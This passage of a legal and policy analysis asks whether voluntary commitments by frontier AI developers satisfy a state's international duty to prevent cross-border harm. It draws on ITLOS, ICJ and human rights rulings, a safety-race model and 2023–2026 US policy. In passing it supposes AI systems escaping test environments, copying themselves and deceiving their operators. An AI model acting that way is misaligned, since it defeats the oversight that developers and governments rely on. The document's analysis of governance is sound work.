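The comparison is useful but imperfect. ITLOS reached its conclusion because the two treaties contain separate obligations, and it did not say that self-set targets are worthless. The International Court of Justice gave such targets some weight, saying in paragraph 314 that full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties "suggests" that a state substantially complies with customary law. Defenders of voluntary commitments could ask for similar credit where a developer follows a serious framework. But the Paris Agreement legally obliges each state to set a target and make it more demanding every five years, whereas in most places no law requires a developer to publish a framework or prevents it from weakening one.

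The court's remarks on risk assessment support the critics more directly. In paragraph 296, it recalls from *Pulp Mills* that a state has not exercised due diligence if nobody assessed the potential effects of an activity that might cause significant harm across a border. Each state decides what the assessment must contain, either in its legislation or when it authorises the project. Companies commonly do these assessments themselves, so the tests in a safety framework might count. But the court assumed that a public authority would set the content, whereas the developer sets it under a voluntary framework.

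### Whether a contract can replace laws

A state that negotiates safety terms with a company does more than one that only notes the company's promises. The ITLOS seabed chamber has ruled on whether such a contract is enough to meet a state's duty, and that ruling is the closest precedent for a government that makes an arrangement with AI developers.

The case began with Nauru, a small island state in the Pacific. A private company may explore the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the Convention calls the Area, only if a state sponsors it. In 2008 Nauru sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. to look for polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of metal-bearing rock. Nauru worried that an accident might leave it with liabilities far beyond its means. In discussions with the International Seabed Authority, which oversees mining in the Area, it heard that a contract with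 the company might be enough to meet its obligations. When members of the Authority's legal commission disagreed, Nauru asked for a court's opinion. Its request, the International Seabed Authority document *Proposal to seek an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2010), summarised the contract it had in mind.

The draft contract was demanding. The company needed Nauru's approval before any exploration or mining, and Nauru could withhold approval until it was satisfied with the company's finances, insurance and permits. Nauru could audit the company and monitor its safety and environmental performance, with free access to its vessels, documents and data. The company had to report its own breaches, send a report every six months during exploration and every quarter during mining, provide bank guarantees, and compensate Nauru for claims against Nauru. After a serious breach, Nauru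 could suspend the work, and it could end its sponsorship if the company did not fix the breach. Nauru asked whether a contract on these terms could meet its obligations.

The chamber answered no in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). It gave several reasons in paragraphs 223 to 226:

- The Convention requires laws, regulations and administrative measures, so a contract alone would not comply with it.
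- Parties other than the company could not use the contract to hold the state to its obligations.
- The contract might be secret, and outsiders would then struggle to check whether the state had done its duty.
- A sponsoring state acts in the common interest of all states, and the chamber held that "contractual arrangements alone" could not satisfy that obligation.

Critics argue that if Nauru's contract was too weak to replace law, published promises such as the Seoul commitments must be even weaker. The commitments give a government no right to approve a model, enter a developer's premises, see its data or suspend its work, and they do not require a developer that exceeds its thresholds to pay compensation.

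Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that the chamber's first reason rests on a treaty clause that expressly requires "laws and regulations" from sponsoring states, and that no such clause governs AI. The closest general text, the International Law Commission's article on implementation, allows "other action" besides legislation. The concern about secrecy does not apply to frontier safety frameworks, because companies publish them, although they may withhold the test results. The chamber also left the choice of measures largely to the sponsoring state. Paragraphs 227 to 230 require the measures to be "reasonably appropriate" within the state's own legal system, and the state to act reasonably and in good faith.

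The chamber did not rely on that clause alone. In paragraph 239, it said that due diligence by its nature requires a sponsoring state to ensure that its contractor's obligations are "made enforceable". Critics treat this as a general principle that a state cannot exercise due diligence through unenforceable obligations. Defenders can point out that the seabed contractor already had obligations under the Convention and its contract with the Authority, which the state had to make enforceable at home. An AI developer has no equivalent international obligations, so paragraph 239 does not directly establish what its home state must do.

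Defenders of voluntary commitments are right that the ruling is a limited precedent, since a court could easily distinguish it from an AI case. But outsiders could not enforce the contract, and that problem applies fully to AI. A neighbouring state could not enforce a developer's promise, and a government that has no power over the developer could not enforce it on the neighbour's behalf.

### What a state answers for when it does not regulate

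A state answers for its own failure to exercise "regulatory due diligence" over private companies, even if their conduct is not attributable to the state. The International Court of Justice gave this reply in paragraph 428 to several states that had argued about emissions, as a government might also argue about AI, that international law holds a state responsible for its own acts and not for those of a private company. Its example was a state that has not taken the "necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction.

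This passage comes closest to describing what critics object to in a purely voluntary AI policy, since the wrong it describes is the absence of regulation. Defenders would emphasise the word "necessary" and argue that if developers would take the same precautions without a law, the law is not necessary and the state has not breached its duty. That argument depends on what the companies actually do, and a government that makes it accepts the risk of being wrong about them. If a developer lowers its standards, the government has to notice and legislate before the harm occurs.

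The timing of the breach is less clear. The court said in paragraph 433 that a state can be responsible whether or not its wrongful act causes harm, so a government that regulated nothing could be in breach before any AI system escaped. But in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, it held that a state breaks its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the first concerns only a failure to regulate and the second a failure to avert a particular event. If a neighbouring state complained before an accident, it would rely on the first statement, and the host government would rely on the second in its defence.

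Compensation would be harder to obtain. The injured state has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and its loss. In the genocide case, the court awarded no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the killings because it could not establish that greater efforts would have averted them. After an AI accident, the host government could argue that the developer had taken every precaution a statute would have required. The critics' reading of the duty is therefore easier to use to argue that a state should pass a law than to claim damages because it did not.

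### What human rights bodies have required

Human rights courts have put the case for binding rules in stronger terms. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights required states to regulate the licensing of dangerous activities and make protective measures compulsory. The case arose from a 1993 methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that buried nearby slum dwellings and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities of the danger. The court held that the right to life requires above all a legal and administrative framework that deters threats to life, and that rules for dangerous activities must suit the particular risk.

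If the court's requirement applies to AI, critics need little else, because a developer's framework is not compulsory and in many places no authority licenses the development of frontier models. But the danger at the tip was well understood, and the public authorities that ran the site had failed to enforce existing standards. Defenders can argue that the case therefore did not examine whether a responsible private operator could make regulation unnecessary. Still, the court stated its requirement for dangerous activities in general, and it would be odd if a private operator's promises reduced a state's duty.

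Twenty years later the same court decided *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*, a complaint by an association of older Swiss women about the effects of climate change. It found that Switzerland had breached their right to respect for private and family life, partly because its legislation on emissions had critical gaps. The court said that states should first put their climate measures into a binding national regulatory framework and then implement them adequately. It allowed states wide discretion over how to cut emissions, but much less over whether to set goals.

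The judgment is the clearest judicial support for binding rules as such, because the court used the word "binding" to describe the national framework. It also gives a reason for caution in applying it to AI. The court declined to apply its earlier environmental case law directly to climate change, because a single source of local pollution differs too much from worldwide emissions. AI differs at least as much from both, though a frontier developer is more like a single local polluter.

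Geography is a more serious difficulty for a neighbouring state. The same court decided *Duarte Agostinho* on the day of the Swiss judgment. Young people from Portugal had complained about emissions from Portugal and 32 other countries, and the court held that the other countries had no jurisdiction over them. The European cases therefore help someone whose own government leaves AI unregulated much more than someone threatened by a developer abroad. Neither case binds the United States, which is outside the European system.

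The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has been more willing to accept claims across borders. Its July 2025 climate opinion, requested by Chile and Colombia, called for "enhanced" due diligence. It said states should pass laws requiring businesses to check and address their effects on human rights and the climate, make them disclose their emissions, and act against misleading environmental claims. This implies that the judges did not think companies' own assurances were sufficient. But they were writing about emissions, and the United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights.

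Only one of the main texts explicitly addresses voluntary corporate action. That text is General Comment No. 16 on business and children's rights, issued in 2013 by the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors compliance with the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Committee said that voluntary codes of conduct and similar initiatives can advance children's rights and that states should encourage them, but that they do not replace state action and regulation.

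Critics can fairly quote this as the view of an international body on the exact issue. But its legal weight is modest, because a general comment guides the interpretation of a treaty without binding states, and the United States is the only United Nations member that has not ratified the Convention. Defenders can add that the committee assumed a duty to regulate under the treaty and warned governments against using voluntary action to avoid it, whereas the two sides here disagree about whether such a duty exists for frontier AI. Defenders might also note that the committee encouraged voluntary measures, which suggests that it saw some value in them.

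### What the courts were not asked

In their accounts of due diligence and responsibility, neither ITLOS nor the International Court of Justice discussed whether a company's voluntary measures can help a state meet its duty. The remark about an "entirely voluntary contribution" concerned states that refuse scrutiny of their climate efforts. The small island states and the General Assembly had asked what governments owe with regard to greenhouse gases, and no government's case depended on an oil company's promise. The opinions therefore neither reject self-regulation nor approve it as a substitute for regulation. Critics have to infer a rejection from the general requirement for legislation, monitoring and enforcement.

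Defenders also point out that paragraph 282 of the 2025 opinion begins "As far as climate change is concerned". On its face, the requirement that rules regulate private operators therefore applies only to climate change. The two preceding paragraphs are broader. Paragraph 280 describes elements of due diligence that matter in any particular situation, "including in the context of climate change", and paragraph 281 states the need for a national system without mentioning the climate. The sensible reading is that 281 gives the general rule and 282 applies it to emissions. But both appear in a discussion of environmental harm, so extending them to AI depends on the assumption that the no-harm rule applies whatever activity causes the harm.

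The opinions of 2011, 2024 and 2025 are also advisory. *Pulp Mills* is binding, but only on Argentina and Uruguay. A government may disagree with all of them. It would then have to explain why the same description of due diligence should apply to a pulp mill, a mining contractor and a power station but not to a frontier AI developer. Pointing out that AI is new would not be enough, because the courts have repeatedly said that the standard changes with scientific and technological knowledge.

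A more practical defence is that most states already have laws that might apply. Companies can be liable for negligence, police can prosecute unauthorised access to computers, and regulators can act against dangerous products. On this view, the state already has a national system that includes legislation and needs no special law on AI. But ITLOS and the International Court of Justice required a system "necessary to regulate the activities in question", and most of these laws operate after someone has been harmed. A system that can only compensate or punish is a poor way to prevent harm that might be irreversible. The defence is stronger where a public authority can use general law to obtain information from a developer or stop a dangerous project before an accident.

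Critics sometimes claim more than the texts support. Paragraphs 281 and 282 call for rules, monitoring and enforcement but do not specify who must write the technical content, which leaves room for co-regulation. Even on the critics' reading, a government could let companies draft most of their own thresholds if a public authority could reject inadequate ones and make developers follow the rest.

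## The case that voluntary commitments can satisfy it

Defenders of voluntary commitments agree that a government must take care over frontier AI, but they argue that it can do so without passing a law. Their legal argument is that a state owes reasonable efforts and may largely choose how to make them. Their practical argument is that AI changes so quickly, and so few people understand it, that developers' promises may be the best protection a government can get.

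### A choice of means

A state can usually make reasonable efforts in more than one way. To reduce the risk of loss of control, a government could license developers, buy only from companies that test their models, pay for safety research, or persuade the few companies concerned to hold back dangerous systems. Defenders argue that if persuasion works, a neighbouring state has no grounds for complaint, because the duty requires a state to take care to prevent harm, not to legislate.

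The best textual support for this argument is the phrase "other action" in Article 5 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. According to the commentary, the phrase covers the various ways states could carry out the duty. The Commission listed particular measures only as guidance and left states to decide which were necessary and appropriate. States may also choose what form an authorisation takes. The Commission expected operators to carry out most risk assessments themselves, and the body that evaluates an assessment for the government can be non-governmental. On this reading, a government could ask a non-profit such as METR to review a developer's tests.

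But the commentary supports defenders less than the phrase "other action" suggests. Article 5 also calls for "suitable monitoring mechanisms", by which the Commission meant the inspections that states generally adopt for hazardous activities. According to the commentary on Article 3, states express their prevention policies in legislation and administrative regulations. If a private body evaluates the risk on a government's behalf, the government accepts responsibility for the conclusions. A government that only reads what a developer publishes has neither appointed an evaluator nor accepted responsibility for any conclusion.

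Defenders can also cite paragraph 287 of the International Court of Justice's climate opinion. The court said that states must take current standards into account when they evaluate environmental risks, and that such standards "may arise from binding and non-binding norms", including recommended technical practices. Defenders can argue that if a non-binding norm can help define proper care, a state whose developers follow the Seoul commitments can say that it meets the current standard.

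This argument fails to separate how much care the law expects from how a state makes sure that companies take that care. A building inspector may use an engineers' handbook that no law prescribes to decide whether a wall is thick enough, but the handbook does not replace the inspector. Non-binding norms are more likely to raise the standard a state must meet than to satisfy its duty. Now that leading companies have agreed in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below a threshold, a government that lets a developer in its country deploy one looks careless. The court was also referring to decisions that states make together under the climate treaties, whereas a developer writes its safety framework alone.

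The court also mentioned states' freedom of choice in two other passages of the opinion. In paragraph 262 it said that states may choose how they co-operate with one another, as long as the means they choose are consistent with good faith and due diligence. In paragraph 306 it allowed them "some discretion in determining the means for regulating" their emissions. Both passages concern the duty to co-operate, not the duty to prevent harm, and in the second the court assumed that states would regulate.

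The choice-of-means argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that international law requires a particular kind of AI statute. It is a weaker defence of a government that has kept no power to inspect or stop a developer, because the texts that let states choose their means nearly always mention monitoring as well.

### Voluntary measures in human rights law

The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, treat voluntary measures more favourably than the court rulings do. The commentary to Principle 3 advises states to meet their duty to protect people from abuses by companies by considering "a smart mix of measures – national and international, mandatory and voluntary". Under Principle 1, states generally have discretion over the steps they take. Principle 3 also asks states to encourage companies to report on their effects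 on human rights. The commentary suggests that courts and officials could give weight to such reports in legal proceedings, as an incentive for companies to produce them.

A defender could say that a government follows this advice when it persuades its developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, but the rest of the text makes that hard to sustain. Principle 3 first tells states to enforce laws that require companies to respect human rights, to assess periodically whether those laws are adequate, and to fill any gaps. Its commentary also warns states not to assume that businesses always prefer, or benefit from, state inaction. It says a legal requirement to report is particularly appropriate where a company's operations pose a significant risk to human rights, which is truer of frontier AI than of most industries.

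People who work with the principles have objected to reading "smart mix" as voluntary measures alone. *The United Nations Guiding Principles for Business and Human Rights* (2024), a draft commentary, quotes a statement that this reading is wrong because the phrase means a combination. According to *Guidance on National Action Plans on Business and Human Rights* (2017), choosing a smart mix implies that governments respect their legal obligations. *Fulfilling the State Duty to Protect*, a statement by Shift, a non-profit that promotes the principles, says that most national plans only list existing measures when they should look for gaps.

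Neither side can settle the matter by citing principles that are not binding on states. Defenders of voluntary commitments can fairly point out that, according to the commentary on Principle 2, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate their companies' activities abroad. But a developer that trains a model at home and loses control of it there is acting within its own state's territory, even if the victims live elsewhere.

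### How a promise can acquire legal force

Some defenders reject the description of these commitments as unenforceable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States through negligence, the part of the law that lets people claim compensation for carelessness. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and cuts off a hospital's electricity, and the families of patients who died sue the developer. Their case would run roughly as follows:

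1. The families show that the developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care.
2. The court decides what reasonable care required, and may look at standards that no law obliged the developer to follow. One candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. A companion document suggests a plan to halt development or deployment of any system that poses unacceptable risk.
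3. The families show that the developer had no such plan, or had one and ignored it.
4. They prove that this failure caused the deaths, and the court orders compensation.

The 2023 White House commitments help at the second step, because they name the NIST framework as an example of how companies can develop and adopt shared standards. A developer cannot escape liability by proving that its rivals were equally careless. In 1932 an American court found against the owner of a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues conclude from this precedent that a developer without a plan to halt would be liable for the damage that followed.

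A government accused of doing nothing can fairly answer that its courts, which are part of the state, can use a company's published promise as evidence against that company. But Kierans and colleagues are predicting what a court would do with AI, not reporting a ruling. NIST tells companies to apply its framework as best suits their needs, which gives a developer room to argue that it did. Kierans and colleagues also don't argue that negligence law makes further action unnecessary. They want NIST to strengthen its framework and suggest that a federal body certify companies' practices.

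Negligence law also works badly for the harm that matters most here. The families would depend on evidence that the developer holds. Even in hospitals, where a doctor supervises the software, Kierans and colleagues describe plaintiffs struggling to show whether the doctor or the system was at fault. The largest accidents could cost more than any company can pay. An American court may also decline a case brought by foreign families and send them to a court in their own country. If precise promises help plaintiffs, a company's lawyers have a reason to recommend vague ones.

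Consumer-protection law offers a more direct way to enforce a company's promise when the company misdescribes its safety tests to customers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, must show that the claim would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice. If it succeeds, it can order the company to stop, and a company that breaks the order faces fines. This enforcement protects only customers, and it can begin only after someone discovers the false claim.

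### Speed and expertise

The practical case is that AI changes quickly and few people understand it. Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice* reports that Chris Meserole made this case for the industry at a 2025 panel. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up to work on safety. He said that safety frameworks help companies identify risks as early as possible in a field that is still experimental. He wanted formal standards eventually, but much faster than the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) produces them. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University added that regulation moves more slowly than the technology.

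Recent history gives them some support. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text designed mainly around particular uses. A developer can move faster. If Anthropic discovers that a test misses a dangerous capability, it can rewrite the test that week, while a ministry would need to consult, draft and publish.

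Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European Commission, answered this on the same panel. According to Acosta, he pointed out that officials can update parts of the AI Act without a new law, and that the code of practice for general-purpose models, drafted with over a thousand participants, brings in the industry's best practices. Legislators can put the lasting duty in the statute and the changing details in a document that is easier to amend. A company that can improve its policy quickly can also weaken it quickly, whereas the time a ministry spends consulting gives outsiders a chance to object.

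Defenders also worry that early rules will teach companies to tick boxes. If a statute lists five tests, a developer has a reason to pass those five and stop looking for other dangers. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the Fukushima disaster which found that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. But they conclude that regulators should demand evidence that a company is actively looking for problems, rather than withdraw. A company can also tick boxes in a framework it wrote itself, and would find it easier because it chose the requirements.

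Another fear is that developers will move to a country with looser rules, so that the danger remains but the first country loses its influence over it. That is a reasonable concern for a small state with one company that could easily move. It is less convincing for the United States, where developers would have to leave behind investors, staff and very large data centres. Governments can also regulate access to their markets, as the European Union does, so moving abroad changes little for a company that still wants to sell there. In paragraph 304 of its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that states must make good-faith efforts to arrive at forms of collective action, although they need not conclude treaties. If that reasoning applies to AI, a government that fears companies will move has a reason to approach other governments about common rules.

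Some proposals would let private bodies do most of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find efficient methods, and the government would check whether they achieved the results it had set. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, has proposed a version that companies could choose to join. Private bodies under government supervision would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Both proposals aim for expertise and speed, but they also give the government a power to license or supervise. A state that adopted either would be practicing a kind of co-regulation, which goes much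 further than accepting the Seoul commitments.

The disagreement about expertise concerns two judgments in a safety framework. The first is factual and covers how likely the model is to copy itself to another computer and whether the safeguards would stop it. Developers are usually best placed to make this judgment because they have the model, its training records and the staff who built it. The second is how much risk to accept on behalf of people who will not share the profits. Knowing how a model works gives nobody special authority on that, just as a chemical engineer is the right person to estimate the chance of a leak but not to decide how many neighbours may be exposed to it.

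Even for the factual judgment, a government needs access to the experts but can still make the decision itself. It can hire some of them, pay independent evaluators and require companies to answer questions. According to Kierans and colleagues, the AI Act lets the European AI Office demand internal documentation from developers whose models pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Such access is becoming more important because companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators seeing them. On Acosta's panel, Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal said that companies' published documentation had become less detailed over the past several years. A government that relies on what developers volunteer may therefore learn less as the models become more dangerous.

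Defenders can still say that a small state may be unable to afford staff who understand frontier models. That is true of many countries, and the law expects less of them, but few of them are home to a frontier developer.

### A model of a safety race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, offer a formal version of the argument against rigid rules. In their mathematical model, two teams race to dominate a market with an AI technology. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignores them. The teams share a small income in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that wins by ignoring precautions may lose everything it has gained in a disaster.

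In the main version, a careless team moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. The race lasts 100 rounds for a careful team, the prize is 10,000, the income in each round is 4 and precautions cost 1. Suppose that carelessness brings a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Their formulas then give these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **This team is careful** | 51 | 0.6 |
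| **This team is careless** | 61 | 31 |

Whatever the rival does, a team earns more by being careless. But if both are careless, each earns 31, whereas each would earn 51 if both were careful. With these speeds, private and common interest conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, being careful is already in each team's own interest. Below it, carelessness is better for both teams in the model, because the faster progress is worth the risk.

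Punishing every careless team helps in the middle range but holds back useful innovation below it, and a regulator often cannot tell which situation it faces. Han and colleagues cite David Collingridge's 1980 point that people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, by which time it is hard to control.

Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other in advance to be careful. The promise counts only if both teams make it. If one breaks it, either an outside institution slows it down or the other team does, which also slows the punishing team. A team that refuses to promise can take risks without being punished, but teams that punish promise-breakers will respond by being careless too. The researchers simulated a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. Voluntary promises produced more caution in the middle range than punishment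 alone, especially where punishing slowed the punishing team a lot, and did not suppress risk-taking where it was beneficial in the model.

The result supports commitments that are voluntary only in the sense that a team is free to make the promise, but is penalised for breaking it. When punishing was costly and not very effective, some teams promised and then cheated. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the promises through legal contracts, which means relying on courts. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent penalty, so a government that cited the model in their defence would be leaving out the penalty that makes promises work in the model.

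The model also leaves out everyone except the racers. In a disaster, the careless team loses its winnings and nobody else loses anything. That is why a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as acceptable in the model, which would be absurd if the disaster meant deaths in another country. The duty to prevent harm exists to protect the people the model leaves out. Including their losses would shrink the range in which risk-taking is beneficial, and so weaken the complaint that blanket rules regulate too much.

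Han and colleagues also point out that a vaccine maker has to satisfy the authorities before it can earn anything, whereas an AI developer can usually release its product and collect the profit. They say their model would have to change to cover vaccines, because the prize would depend on having followed the safety procedures. A government could make the AI race more like the vaccine race by requiring approval before release. The government would then rely less on the teams' willingness to punish each other.

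### Who bears the harm: an invented example

Counting the harm to outsiders changes the calculation even for a company with no rival. In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer is deciding whether to run one more safety test before releasing a model. The test would cost it $20 million, with $5 million for the work and $15 million in sales lost to a rival during the delay. Skipping the test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, most of it abroad. The developer itself would lose $5 billion of business in such an accident.

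The expected damage from skipping the test is one thousandth of $100 billion, or $100 million, so for the world as a whole the test is worth five times its cost. The developer's own expected loss is one thousandth of $5 billion, or $5 million. A company that counted only its own money would skip the test and come out $15 million ahead. Reputation or liability can change its decision, depending on the figures:

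| Invented circumstances | Expected loss to the developer if it skips | Cost of the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further pressure | $5 million | $20 million | Skip |
| Customers would withdraw $60 million of business if they found out, and the chance of that is 30% | $23 million | $20 million | Test |
| The same, but the chance is 10% | $11 million | $20 million | Skip |
| After an accident, victims always win damages, up to the company's whole value of $40 billion | $40 million | $20 million | Test |
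| The same, but victims win only one time in four | About $14 million | $20 million | Skip |
| Victims always win, but the test costs $60 million | $40 million | $60 million | Skip |

Reputation works when outsiders are likely to find out, which is hard to ensure if the developer decides what to publish. Liability works when victims can prove their case and the company can pay. In the last row, the company cannot pay. The test is still worth doing for the world, since it costs $60 million and prevents $100 million of expected damage, but the company has less reason to run it because it cannot lose more than it owns. The worse the possible accident, the larger the part of the harm that no lawsuit can make the developer pay for.

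Reciprocity between rivals can also help. Suppose the rival notices the skipped test and skips its own tests from then on, so that neither company gains a lead. On each later release, the developer saves the $5 million cost of testing but bears its own expected loss of $5 million. It also loses $3 million on average because an accident at the rival would damage the whole industry, so it is $3 million worse off per release than if both had kept testing. Since it gained $15 million by skipping the first test, it loses overall only if the two companies compete over more than five further releases. If both believe that the next model will decide who dominates the market, the threat of retaliation does very little to deter skipping.

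Defenders can object that developers do not act only on calculated self-interest. Many people who run or work for these companies say that they fear a catastrophe, and some may run a test that loses money because they think it is right. Their concern is a real protection, and it may explain why developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them to. But a neighbouring state cannot rely on that concern lasting through a change of management or a bad financial year. Directors would also die in an accident that killed everyone, but they may still give strangers' lives less weight than they deserve when deciding what risks to take.

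A government that relies on voluntary commitments is making a bet that depends on what each company's tests cost, who would find out if the company skipped one, how much it could pay, and how long it expects the race to last. The government cannot judge that bet without this information, which the company may refuse to supply if its commitments are purely voluntary.

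## How the United States turned from binding rules to voluntary commitments

In October 2023 the United States government set out to collect much of the information it would need to judge developers' promises. It abandoned that policy fifteen months later, and federal measures since then have depended mostly on companies' consent. Several American states have meanwhile passed binding laws, which the federal government has tried to discourage.

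### The reporting duties of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after seven companies made their voluntary commitments at the White House. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models with possible military or criminal uses, or that intended to. The reports had to cover:

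- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about the dangers it found.

Until the government issued its own guidance on testing, the results that developers reported to it had to include any tests of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. But this interim rule covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had not tested for one of these abilities had no result to report.

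The duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of computing clusters able in theory to perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster at that threshold would need nearly twelve days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the government would have known about every site that could train a covered model faster than that.

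The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which the law firm Covington (2023) describes as a Korean War-era law that lets the president speed up and expand supplies. Section 4.2 used the Act to obtain information but gave the Commerce Department no power to refuse or halt a model, so a neighbouring state could at most have hoped that American officials would see a danger coming. The duties also came from a president's order, not a new statute, so the next president could cancel them by signing another order.

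### Revocation and the campaign against state laws

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later, he issued another order telling senior officials to end all the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which describes a race "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The Arms Control Association says the White House saw the race as mainly one with China and thought a hands-off policy would win it.

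With no federal rules, most new rules for developers came from the states. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the order linked states' eligibility for federal broadband money to those laws. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to start work on a federal disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement on when federal law overrides state laws that would require AI models to deceive. None of these steps repealed a state law. The next day the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argued that only Congress could override the states.

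The Justice Department also intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law has little to do with catastrophic accidents, but the intervention showed that the administration would support a developer against a state in court.

A Utah bill, HB 286, dealt more directly with loss of control. Sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, it covered developers that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (quoted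 in Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

In March the White House published a framework for the AI law it wanted from Congress. According to a machine-made summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the framework would override state AI laws without creating any new regulatory bodies.

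### Government review by consent

The administration moved partly back towards oversight in the summer of 2026, when it began to treat AI models as a cybersecurity problem. On 2 June Trump signed an order whose full text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a review that works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, develops classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Its director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
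2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The developer can decline at every stage that involves it. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

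The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless saw "significant institutional architecture" in the order, and called the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. This assessment is fair, because NSA testers may find things that a developer missed or preferred not to look for. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post by Goryachev (2026), reports that officials met Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August to review the finished framework.

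The Congressional Research Service identified three possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Of these, the definition matters most for loss of control. The tests measure hacking ability, which would help a model escape, but a model could deceive its operators without being an exceptional hacker. The 30 days are also counted back from a model's release, so a model that a company kept for its own use would have no such period.

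The same research note briefly mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. It does not name the legal power that officials used. The episode suggests that the federal government can force a developer to act when officials are alarmed enough, whatever its general policy. This would only partly reassure a neighbouring state, because US officials would have to learn of the next danger in time and decide to intervene again.

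### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. It takes its name from an order issued the same day that told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump signed the Accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, now part of his company SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

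The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. It opens with a statement that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and then sets out four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It will also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
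2. **An internal team.** The company will empower staff to check that the controls work and that it fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body will assess whether the controls are working as intended.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors will receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.
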